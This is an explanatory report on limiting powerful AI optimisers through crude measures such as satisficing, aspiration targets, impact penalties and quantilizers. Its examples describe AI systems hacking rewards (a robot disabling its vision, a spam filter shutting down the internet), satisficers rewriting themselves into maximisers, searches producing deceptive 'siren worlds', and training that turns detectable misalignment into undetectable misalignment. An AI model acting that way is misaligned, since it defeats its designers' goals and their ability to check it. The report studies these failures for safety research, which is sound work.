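# Crude measures for limiting a powerful AI optimiser

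## Why a simple goal is dangerous and what a crude measure is

In AI safety research, a crude measure is a simple quantity that limits or selects what an AI system does without defining what is valuable. Examples include how much the system changes the world, how far its behaviour is from what people ordinarily do, and how much computing time it may use. Researchers study these measures because nobody can yet write down everything people care about in a form that a machine could safely pursue, and because a powerful machine could do great harm while pursuing a simpler goal.

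### The spam filter

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on some target. The score is a utility function if it rates states of the world as the system models them, and a reward if the system receives it as an input (Taylor et al., 2016). The letter u stands for the score on the task alone.

Suppose a company asks an AI to filter spam from its staff's email, and sets u to minus the number of spam messages that arrive each day. A weak system raises u as the company expects, by reading and sorting incoming messages. Say this cuts the count from 200 a day to 3. A system with far more reach could shut down the internet, which cuts the count to 0 and so scores three points higher on u than the best ordinary filter. *AI risk*, an introductory essay on the web forum LessWrong, also lists killing all the spammers, or everyone, as solutions. *Low Impact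 Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the same example alongside one of an AI that cures a patient's cancer by destroying every cell in her body.

The company wants useful email in a world that otherwise goes on much as before. The spam count is a proxy, a score that stands in for that goal. Nobody wrote down the part about the rest of the world because no human employee would need to be told. The AI may understand perfectly what the company meant, but *AI risk* points out that this does not help if the system's choices follow only the score its programmers wrote.

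Leaving something out of an objective can lead an optimiser to push it to an extreme, not just neglect it. Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because the optimiser will change anything outside the objective if doing so increases u even slightly, and will keep changing it until there is no more gain.

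*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a household example of the same problem. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The paper calls this a negative side effect and distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which the system finds an easy solution that satisfies the reward formula but defeats its purpose. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The spam AI could cause an enormous side effect by cutting off the internet, or it could hack its reward by relabelling every spam message as legitimate.

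These thought experiments concern systems that maximise a written score. Present language models do not fit that description neatly, but developers still train them on proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these proxies are usually built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks by programs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds in which the visible reward differs from the designers' real objective. Without any training on the tasks, the models scored high on the visible reward and worse on the hidden safety objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so good scores on such tests also warrant caution.

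The obvious remedy is to add the missing things to u, but Armstrong and Levinstein describe how the list tends to need extending. The designers first add a clause against killing people. As the AI becomes more powerful, they need clauses against imprisoning people, then against making them less happy or less free, because each new ability gives the AI ways of raising u that the existing clauses don't cover. Value specification means completing the list by stating or teaching everything people care about, so that maximising the result would be safe. *AI risk* observes that philosophers have been failing to state it for millennia. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the list unfinished and try to make the AI's overall effect small, so that many goals that would be unsafe on their own become tolerable.

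### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For an optimiser, this means that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal, and the gap between them tends to grow, when the optimiser searches hard for high scores.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In its basic set-up, every possible state of the world has a true value G, hidden from the person choosing, and a visible proxy score. The person keeps only the states whose proxy score is above some threshold, and a higher threshold means more pressure.

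- *Regressional*: choosing a high proxy score also means choosing a large error in the proxy's favour. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will do better than chance and still be disappointed.
- *Extremal*: strong optimisation leads into states unlike those in which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal. A wind gauge is a fair guide to storm damage until the wind exceeds what the instrument can register.
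- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal occur together, but the proxy does not produce the goal, so forcing up the proxy achieves nothing. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- *Adversarial*: other agents with aims of their own learn which proxy is in use and manipulate it. In colonial India, the story goes, British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

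The expected damage depends a lot on the kind of error. In the regressional case, the proxy equals G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, a plan that scores 10 points above the mean is worth about 5 points more than average, and one that scores 20 above is worth about 10 more. The proxy overstates the gain, but plans with higher scores are still better on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this changes when the errors follow a power law, a distribution in which huge values are far more common, with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scorers, a higher proxy score then goes with a lower true value. A sample of ordinary cases may not reveal this, because the problem occurs in the rare extremes.

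Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the four forms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They find the extremal form especially worrying because it can arrive with little or no warning. Among ordinary spam filters, for example, less spam goes with a better inbox. Shutting down the internet would also reduce spam, but it lies outside the range of tests on ordinary filters. A company that had watched a weak system for years would therefore have seen only evidence that less spam means a better inbox.

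Optimisation pressure, written λ, is how strongly a choice leans towards high scores, from a random pick to exact maximisation. If a proxy is sound under light pressure and fails under heavy pressure, a designer can stay in the sound range by holding λ down, without repairing the proxy. This is the basic case for restraint, but it is difficult to know how much pressure is too much. Taylor et al. noted that researchers had no clear way to measure how hard a system is optimising, and so no direct way to penalise it. Designers can measure only cruder quantities.

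### Armstrong's term

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, named such shortcuts "crude measures". He defined a crude measure as a method that relies on features of the world to make an incomplete solution work, even though its user has not fully specified those features.

Armstrong compared crude measures to the way politicians obtained the atomic bomb. They supplied money and administrators to physicists who had a detailed model of nuclear reactions, and got a weapon without ever understanding how it worked. Their method succeeded because of something outside it, the physicists' knowledge. The same spending twenty years earlier would have failed, and Germany's smaller effort along similar lines went nowhere. Still, the politicians understood people and institutions well enough to make a reasonable bet. Armstrong doubted that those who propose crude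 measures for AI know as much about the features they are betting on.

Armstrong had in mind proposals that an AI should pursue a single attractive quantity, such as complexity or respect. The standard way to refute one is to describe a bad situation that scores higher than a good one, then make the bad one worse. For example, a lifeless planet covered in intricate machinery would score higher on complexity than a quiet village, so an AI maximising complexity would build the machinery. Armstrong thought this method worked so reliably that repeating it for each new proposal taught people little. He wanted a general category for such proposals, with known ways to make them safer. He thought the main danger was optimisation itself, whether an AI maximises the measure or someone picks its most extreme interpretation, and he suggested choosing goals that score just above a threshold instead.

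Armstrong's term covers any shortcut of this kind, including a quantity for an AI to maximise, but this report covers only measures that limit an optimiser. Such a measure, written m, has to pass a different test from the one that complexity fails. Disasters that score well on the task score u must have a high m, so that the limit rules them out, and some useful way of doing the task must have a low m. A low m does not have to mean that an outcome is good, because the AI's reason to act comes from u. A disaster that stays under the limit is therefore a counterexample to the measure's safety, while ruling out a harmless and useful plan only reduces performance.

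### Four things to limit

A designer can limit the score an AI is asked to reach, how far it departs from ordinary behaviour, how much it changes the world, or how many resources it uses. Each limit depends on a different fact about the world and is only as reliable as that fact.

The company could lower its demands and accept any plan that removes 95% of the spam. An agent that accepts any option above a threshold is a satisficer. This approach relies on the system coming across ordinary plans first. Taylor et al. show how that can fail. An AI that must have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips might first consider making as many as physically possible, and that plan may well pass because the threshold sets a minimum but no maximum.

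Keeping close to ordinary behaviour deals with the excess more directly. The company could start from what mail administrators actually do, such as adjusting rules and blocking senders, and let the AI favour the more effective of these actions. This trusted starting distribution is called the base policy. Administrators almost never shut down the internet, so a system that stays close to their behaviour will almost never do so either. Their values have already shaped what they do, so nobody has to state those values or explain to the system why a shutdown would be bad. The base policy must be safe to sample from and include actions good enough to finish the job, and Taylor et al. regard finding one as the main problem with the approach.

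A limit on change to the world leans on the present state of affairs. Amodei and colleagues argue that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random large change is more likely to hurt than to help. Armstrong and Levinstein write the overall score as

U = u − μR

where R is the impact penalty, a number that grows with the AI's effect on the world, and μ sets how heavily it counts. They also put a ceiling on u and none on R, so that the system cannot buy a huge impact with a huge task score. With the spam filter, u can never rise above zero, while the penalty for shutting down the internet could be as large as the designers like.

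The penalty is now part of the score, however, so the optimiser works on it as hard as on everything else, and Goodhart's law applies to m as well as to u. Taylor et al. imagine a system that builds a house and then keeps the owner out, because a house with a family living in it would change the world more than an empty one.

The last option is to ration computing time, money or the number of actions, on the assumption that causing a catastrophe takes a lot of them. Makers of computer games have long done something similar. Most people don't enjoy playing against a chess program at full strength, and "challenge the player, but not too much" is hard to write as a goal, so developers restrict how far ahead the program searches, as Taylor et al. recount. The ration holds in a game because the program has no way to get more. But an AI with access to the wider world might acquire more computers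 or hand the work to another system, and a single well-aimed message can do a lot of damage while using almost none of the ration.

Limits also make a system less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, objects that optimising less strongly weakens an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong planning would be harmless, and does not expect the benefits to justify this loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more favourable. In its mathematical model, a capable agent with a flawed goal causes catastrophe, but the same agent under a tight enough constraint improves on present-day performance. The DeepMind agenda compares the limited agent with a stronger one that other safeguards keep in check, whereas the 2026 paper compares it with the world as it is now. The loss of usefulness therefore looks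 large if those other safeguards work, and much smaller if they do not.

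## Accepting a good enough score instead of the highest

Designers can accept a good enough score when they choose an AI's goal, or they can build an AI that accepts a good enough score when it chooses a plan. Armstrong's 2015 proposal takes the first approach. Designers use a crude measure m to compare possible goals, and deliberately reject the ones that score highest.

### Choosing a goal just above a threshold

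First, a computer draws a large number of utility functions at random. Each should be about as complex as human values, meaning that full descriptions of the two would be about the same length. For each candidate u, the designers predict the future that would follow if they built an AI to maximise u, and they score that future with m. In Armstrong's example, m is the approval of simulated humans, who rate the future on a numerical scale.

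The designers then set a threshold and pick any candidate whose expected rating lies just above it. Armstrong suggested setting the threshold by asking how good a future people can realistically expect, and how highly honest judges would rate it if nobody had manipulated them. If the answer is 80 out of 100, a candidate at 81 is acceptable and one at 99.9 is suspicious.

A bad candidate might satisfy a single measure by luck or trickery, so Armstrong would add others. The candidate should score reasonably on all of them and extremely on none, without having been built to do so. He compared this to a Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The test is most informative when the computer hasn't been trained for it. Similarly, he thought it insanely dangerous to program an AI to preserve human happiness, but somewhat reassuring if an AI with a different goal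 turned out to preserve it.

The selected AI still maximises u as hard as it can. The threshold limits only the designers' search among goals, so they must rely on the predictions and ratings to rule out any candidate whose goal leaves out something important.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) makes the case against choosing the highest-scoring option. Armstrong imagines an evil AI that can act only by proposing future worlds, which people inspect and then approve or reject. The inspectors have a limited set of checks: their own values, the questions they think of asking and the summaries they use. A future universe is far more complicated than these checks, so the AI can design a world that passes all of them but hides enormous suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong calls this a siren world. The argument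 doesn't depend on the evil AI, because a search through all possible worlds would come across the same world even if nobody had designed it.

Siren worlds may be rare, because a world full of hidden misery also needs the machinery to hide it. Good worlds that look just as attractive may therefore outnumber them. Armstrong also warns of marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. Suppose one world contains happy people who live as they please, and another contains puppets whose controller can make them smile and report contentment all day. The puppets will score higher, because happy people spend much of their time on things that do not display their happiness. Adding an automatic check does not solve this, because the search will then favour worlds that both pass the check and impress the inspectors.

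The best-looking world is probably not the best one, but it could still be better than a random acceptable world. If the ratings are the best available estimate of value, the top-rated world may still be the best choice, as it is when a proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed. Armstrong answered that making a world look good uses resources that could have made it better. He suggested, for example, that the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. This is plausible for the highest scores in an enormous search, but much less so for the best of a few dozen options, none of which is likely to be near the extreme.

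The number of worlds searched therefore matters as well as the threshold. Armstrong thought that someone who ranked a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to meet a siren or marketing world, but also very unlikely to find a good one. Finding a good one would probably take at least a trillion, and the risk of deception grows with the number searched. He suggested searching among the results of real decisions instead. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible worlds. Because people chose these decisions for their importance, the results are much more likely to include an acceptable world than the same number of random worlds. The method fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval.

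### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the ten top-scoring candidates are all deceptive, and 300 good candidates and 100 bad ones score just above the threshold. Designers who take the highest scorer always fail, while those who pick at random from the 400 succeed 75% of the time. If they first filter the 400 with another measure, which all the good candidates pass but only a tenth of the bad ones do, 300 good and 10 bad remain, and a random pick succeeds about 97% of the time.

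Most of the benefit here comes from choosing at random. If the designers drew from all 410 candidates, including the ten deceptive ones, they would still succeed 73% of the time with the first measure alone.

One objection is that the result follows from the assumed proportions. The table gives results for other proportions, all calculated on the assumption that every good candidate passes the added measure.

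| Good candidates | Bad candidates | Share of bad that pass the added measure | Success with one measure | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 10% | 75% | 97% |
| 100 | 300 | 10% | 25% | 77% |
| 4 | 396 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 300 | 100 | 90% | 75% | 77% |

In the bottom row, the added measure is almost useless because the same tricks raise the score on both. Simulated approval and reported happiness might fail together in this way, since smiling puppets would score well on each. The result also depends on the assumption about the top ten. If nine of them were good, a random pick from the ten would succeed 90% of the time and beat the threshold.

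Each measure in the table multiplies the odds of good to bad by the ratio of their pass rates. In the top row, odds of 3 to 1 and a ratio of 10 give 30 to 1. This makes Armstrong's starting point look very weak. If human values took only 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen typed characters, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ candidates of that length, or roughly 10³⁰. If only one were safe, the designers would need thirty independent measures, each as good as the one in the top row, to bring the odds to about even. Many utility functions might lead to an acceptable future, which would greatly improve the odds, but nobody knows how many do.

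Selection of this kind is more promising when the candidates come from people who are trying to make a safe system. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, supposes that developers have a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an AI with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of these good AIs and 10% of the bad ones. If the developers train an AI to pass the test, MacDermott expects the chance of a good one to stay at about 10%, because training will mostly turn detectable failures into undetectable ones. If they instead keep the test out of training, discard any AI that fails it and try another method from the list, the chance that an AI that passes is good rises to 50%. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering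 a prize for the translation will attract people with translation software.

The gain almost disappears with a worse list and a worse test. If 1% of the methods work and good AIs are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, MacDermott puts the final chance at 2%. Repeated trials are also expensive. On the original figures 18% of AIs pass, so developers would train an average of between five and six for each one they kept. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, considers training runs that cost $10 billion each. It adds that methods from one research community are likely to share mistakes, so every failure is also evidence against the methods still on the list.

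The reply argues that developers should not always hold a test back from training. A weak system may be unable to fake a test that a stronger version could fake easily, so training on the test early could raise the share of good AIs enough to outweigh the damage to the test. Armstrong's rule against building candidates to satisfy the measures keeps those measures informative, but it can mean starting with fewer good candidates.

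### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, and an extreme plan can meet it as easily as a mild one. Armstrong gave an example in 2015 of an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent would also meet the threshold if it turned the universe into cream cheese and then pressed the button. Its goal doesn't define the minimum that people expect it to do, so designers have to add a rule for choosing among the plans that pass. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random among the better ordinary actions.

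If the threshold applies to the expected score, an agent can also meet it with a gamble that will almost certainly fail. In Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a satisficer has to reach an expected total of nine paperclips, and can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A reader of the essay pointed out that it could equally accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is then ten. Designers can prevent this by capping the count at nine before calculating the expected value, and having the agent maximise that value. Such an agent gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it can always become slightly more certain that it has nine, so it might go on counting them forever.

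Armstrong went on to argue that a satisficer may have reason to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser will do at least as well in expectation as a satisficer with the same utility function and abilities. So a satisficer that could reach its threshold through a complicated plan could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. If rewriting itself is easier, a search for any adequate plan may well find that option first.

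In a game-show example from the discussion of the essay, a satisficer needs an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether it gets eight paperclips or goes on to another round, where it can take nine or refuse them and receive ten. It would take the nine in that round, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would refuse the nine and so expects (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which means the satisficer can reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser.

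The example works because the satisficer judges each move separately. If it could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, it could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting anything, although in this game it would then behave just like a maximiser. A satisficer whose ordinary plan already reaches the threshold has no need to change. But nothing in its goal rules out the change, and it might build a maximising helper that keeps running after the satisficer stops. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless very good rules exclude these routes.

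Another reader proposed scoring the agent 1 if it ends up with between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent has no reason to become a paperclip maximiser, because too many paperclips would count as failure. Armstrong replied that the agent is already a maximiser, but of a bounded score. It will do whatever makes a result between 8 and 11 most certain, which could again mean endless checking.

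### Aiming at a target in expectation

Aspiration-based agents also have a two-sided target, but they don't maximise the chance of hitting it. The user chooses a measurable quantity, such as a number of apples, and sets an acceptable value or range for its expected total. *Aspiration-based designs 2* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes the simplest version, which has a single quantity and an exact target.

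1. For every action, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected total it could reach if it took that action.
2. It gives each action its own target: the overall target if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the overall target and one whose target is at or above it.
4. It chooses randomly between these two actions, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the overall target.
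5. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range now open to it, and repeats the process.

Suppose a household robot aims to bring home 2.5 apples on average. If it walks to the market, it can buy one or two packs of three, so walking has a range of 3 to 6. Public transport gets it there before closing time only two times in three, so the range is 2 to 4. Staying at home gives 0. If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two actions, their targets are 3 and 0. It walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, for an average of 2.5.

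If the robot instead considers staying at home and public transport, the target for public transport is already 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, and the robot takes public transport with certainty. When it reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It reaches the market two times in three, and two thirds of 3.75 is again 2.5.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this procedure always meets the target in expectation, provided the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world gives the right probabilities. The guarantee covers only the average. In their example, an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target in expectation by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

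Their algorithm is meant to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions, but it can do so only if it picks a suitable pair in step 3. If neither action's range contains the overall target, the agent has to get as little as possible after the higher action, or as much as possible after the lower one. The robot that walked to the market did this when it bought the smallest amount on sale. Going to such an extreme is harmless when the target is a number of apples, but it could be disastrous when the target is a temperature.

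*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent picks one action freely, adds others that pull the expected totals back towards the target, and chooses among them at random, giving the free action as much probability as the target allows. A quantity can also record whether an event happens, scored 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, so that its expected value is the event's probability. Users could then require the chance of a runaway greenhouse effect to stay below some small figure. This deals with the problem of averages, but only for disasters that someone has listed.

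The agent still has to choose well among the many policies that meet the target. SatisfIA's project description, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, presents this freedom as the main advantage of the approach. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, will maximise a score, but a great many will score within a given range. Designers can use crude, general safety criteria to choose among them, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings or how unusual its behaviour is. Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the action that scores best on such criteria, because the agent would then be maximising again. They prefer a random choice that favours safer actions.

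The project assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and that training does not alter it. This excludes agents that consist of a single trained network, as many language-model agents do. Dima and colleagues describe numerical experiments on how much computing the method needs in small, randomly generated environments, but these do not test whether it prevents harm.

### Whether language models keep to bounded targets

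A designer can give a language model a bounded target in its instructions, but the model may not keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple games. Each model played each game ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step it received the rules, the full history and its separate scores on each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The behaviour the designers wanted also scored highest, so a model could not gain by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

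In one game, the model had to hold a quantity near a target while the quantity drifted at random, much as a body regulates its temperature. The model gained a point for each unit it added, but once the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded. They did much worse in a version with two independent quantities, where both sometimes pushed one quantity far past its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. The logs in their paper are a selection of clear failures, and some runs went well from start to finish.

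In one of the selected runs, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps and then kept adding to a quantity that was already too high, which ended 227 units above its target. In another, the amount it added per step grew from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and the quantity finished nearly 11,000 units too high. Under the game's rules, step 99 gained the model 325 points and lost it more than 100,000.

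In another game, the model could add ten units per step, divided between two totals. Both totals could grow without limit, but each added unit earned less as its total grew, and there was a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. They started at 110 and 120, so balancing them would have brought both to about 615. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the same total and finished with 1,076 and 154. On the last step, those ten units earned about 0.9 points, when they would have earned about 6.3 in the smaller total, not counting the penalty.

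In another game, the models harvested a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed the resource's regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then harvested too little, often repeating the same short cycle of actions.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, or falling back on a general tendency to treat more as better. These are hypotheses, and they did not study the models' internal workings. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

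An explicit reminder to balance the two totals improved performance but did not prevent failure. In one run with the reminder, GPT-4o mini put everything into a single total from step 6 onwards. The limit of ten units per step held throughout because the program running the game ignored any larger request and asked the model again, but nothing outside the model enforced the balance between the totals.

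## Choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed the quantilizer. This agent settles for a good score but, unlike a satisficer, favours ordinary plans. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

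### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base policy, a task score u and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. It draws a large number of actions from the base policy.
2. It ranks them by expected u.
3. It keeps the top fraction q and picks one of these at random.

With 10,000 draws and a q of 0.01, a quantiliser picks one of the best 100 at random. If q is 1, it imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, though only over actions the base policy could produce.

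Suppose the company with the spam problem uses its mail administrators' behaviour as the base policy. The figures here are invented.

| Action | Share of base policy | Spam left per day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the filter alone | 50% | 200 |
| Adjust the rules | 40% | 60 |
| Block the worst senders | 9% | 20 |
| Install a better filter | 0.9999% | 3 |
| Shut down the internet | 0.0001% | 0 |

The last two rows together make up the best-scoring 1%. With a q of 0.01, the quantilizer chooses only between these two actions and multiplies the share of each by 100. It therefore installs a better filter 99.99% of the time and shuts down the internet 0.01% of the time.

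The next table shows the results for other values of q, along with log₂(1/q), the number of bits of selection. One bit means choosing from the better half of the base policy, and each further bit halves the pool.

| q | Bits of selection | Average spam per day | Chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 126 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 18 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
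| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 2.97 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0 | certain |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 removes most of the remaining spam. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 removes almost no more, but makes a shutdown a hundred times more likely. Demski and Garrabrant compare this setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A company that tuned q by the spam count would see only improvement before a shutdown, because the count doesn't measure that risk.

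### The guarantee

Write p(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does. An action in the top fraction gets p(a)/q, and an action below it gets 0. An action on the boundary gets something in between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, on any scale where harm is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

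expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of. If c is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for the rest, the bound limits the chance of catastrophe. For example, if one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The risk reaches this limit only when every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%, as the shutdown does. If catastrophic actions score badly on u, the quantilizer never takes them.

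Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected u. Suppose a rule takes some action a with a probability above p(a)/q. For a harm function that is 1 for that action and 0 for everything else, the rule's expected harm is more than 1/q times the base policy's, which breaks the guarantee. Any rule that keeps the guarantee for every harm function must therefore obey the same cap on each action. A quantilizer gets the most expected u under this cap because it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out.

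*When to use quantilization*, a 2019 essay by Ryan Carey, explains that varying q gives the best possible trade-off between u and the guaranteed limit on harm. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem matters more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which language model developers already use. The theorem applies when designers can easily specify a policy they know to be safe but can say almost nothing about what harm would look like.

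The same bound limits the damage from an inaccurate u. Demski and Garrabrant treat the amount by which u overrates an action as the harm. If u overrates ordinary actions by 0.05 points on average, then at a q of 0.01 it overrates the quantilizer's choices by at most 5 points on average. So u can be badly wrong about some actions, as long as it is accurate on average over the base policy. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably be fine, but someone who searches hard for the apple with the highest score may end up with the rotten one.

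Bits of selection also measure optimisation pressure, λ, but only relative to a chosen base policy. Each extra bit doubles the maximum risk. The number of bits also equals the KL divergence between the quantilizer and the base policy, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Penalties on KL divergence, common in the training of language models, limit this departure on average, but a quantilizer caps the increase in every action's probability.

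Another way to think about bits is to imagine giving a powerful, untrusted optimiser a numbered list of 128 plans drawn from the base policy and letting it reply only with a number, which takes seven bits. It could choose the worst plan on the list but could not write a new one, so the reply is safe only if the list contains few dangerous plans. The same kind of bound applies here, because no plan can become more than 128 times as likely as it was under the base policy. This set-up also resembles older proposals to confine a powerful AI by restricting its output, so people who distrust those proposals may distrust quantilizers too.

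### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of 10 steps with a q of 0.1, each step can make the chosen action up to ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. If a disaster requires ten particular steps that ordinary behaviour would produce once in a trillion attempts, the agent could cause it as often as once in a hundred attempts.

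The agent could instead draw whole ten-step plans from the base policy and pick from the best tenth of them. The bound is then ten for the whole task, so the risk of the same disaster is at most one in 100 billion. To match this, an agent that chose step by step would need a q of about 0.79 at every step, so it could discard only the worst fifth of its options.

But quantilizing whole plans makes the agent less useful. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and one ordinary action in ten is good at each step, independently of the others. An average ordinary plan then has one good step, and a plan from the best tenth usually has two or three. Only one ordinary plan in ten billion is good at every step. To choose such a plan reliably, the agent would need a q of one in ten billion, which brings back the weak bound.

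Step-by-step choice is safer if the decisions are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each. In that case, ten steps at a q of 0.1 raise the expected total by a factor of at most ten. But harm can also come from a pattern in the decisions. For example, a trading system might decide every minute whether to buy or sell one share, with a base policy that does each half the time. Over a million minutes, the trades could encode a dangerous program, which another computer might record and run. The base policy would almost never produce that exact sequence, but an agent that chose each trade separately could produce it without making any trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base policy.

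This example is far-fetched, but ordinary projects also depend on how their many small steps fit together. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in some settings, including repeated games.

### Where the base policy comes from

Demski and Garrabrant ask where designers would get a trusted distribution and how they would estimate its average error. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. In practice this would probably mean training a model to imitate people, and the bound would then apply to the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the model shut down the internet once in 10,000 actions instead of once in a million, the risk at a q of 0.01 could reach one in a hundred.

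Records of past behaviour do not easily rule this out. If 10,000 recorded actions contain no shutdown, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. With a q of 0.01, the bound is 3%. To support a rate as low as one in a million, the company would need about three million recorded actions without a shutdown, and administrators would have to keep behaving the same way.

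Random behaviour is no substitute for ordinary behaviour in a quantilizer's base policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules, including a quantilizer with a uniform base policy, in which every option is equally likely. It argues that rules whose choices change readily with their goal tend to favour options that keep the most outcomes within reach, which often means gaining power. A uniform base policy contains no human judgement about which of these options are acceptable.

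A good base policy helps little if useful actions are too rare in it. The top fraction consists mainly of useful actions only when q is no larger than their share. If one ordinary action in a thousand would solve the problem and one in a million is catastrophic, a q of 0.001 gives a risk of at most one in a thousand. If only one in a billion would solve it, q must be so small that the bound no longer rules out certain catastrophe. A quantilizer may therefore suit spam filtering, which people already do fairly well, but be of little use for finding a cure that no human researcher is likely to think of. For simple tasks, designers can make useful actions more common by preparing the surroundings. An agent that has to make one paperclip is more likely to find an ordinary way to do it if someone leaves wire and pliers within reach.

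Ordinary behaviour can also do harm when a system repeats it on a large scale. If each decision carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, a service that makes 10,000 decisions a day would cause about one catastrophe a day on average. The harm may depend on how many copies of a system act together. One person who sells shares has almost no effect on the market, but a million copies of an agent selling at the same moment could crash it. A base policy that describes individual people does not cover this combined effect, so designers would need one that describes the behaviour of all the copies together.

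Another difficulty is that ordinary actions may have large effects, good or bad. Suppose half of them eventually do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, in ways that people cannot foresee. People who choose among them at random do no net harm on average. A quantilizer might keep only harmful actions, if these scored better on u. The bound doesn't prevent this, because it counts the harm and ignores the good that balanced it. The expected harm of the base policy is then 50 units, so at a q of 0.01 the bound allows up to 5,000 units, far more than the 100 that any action can do. MIRI warns in its summary that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

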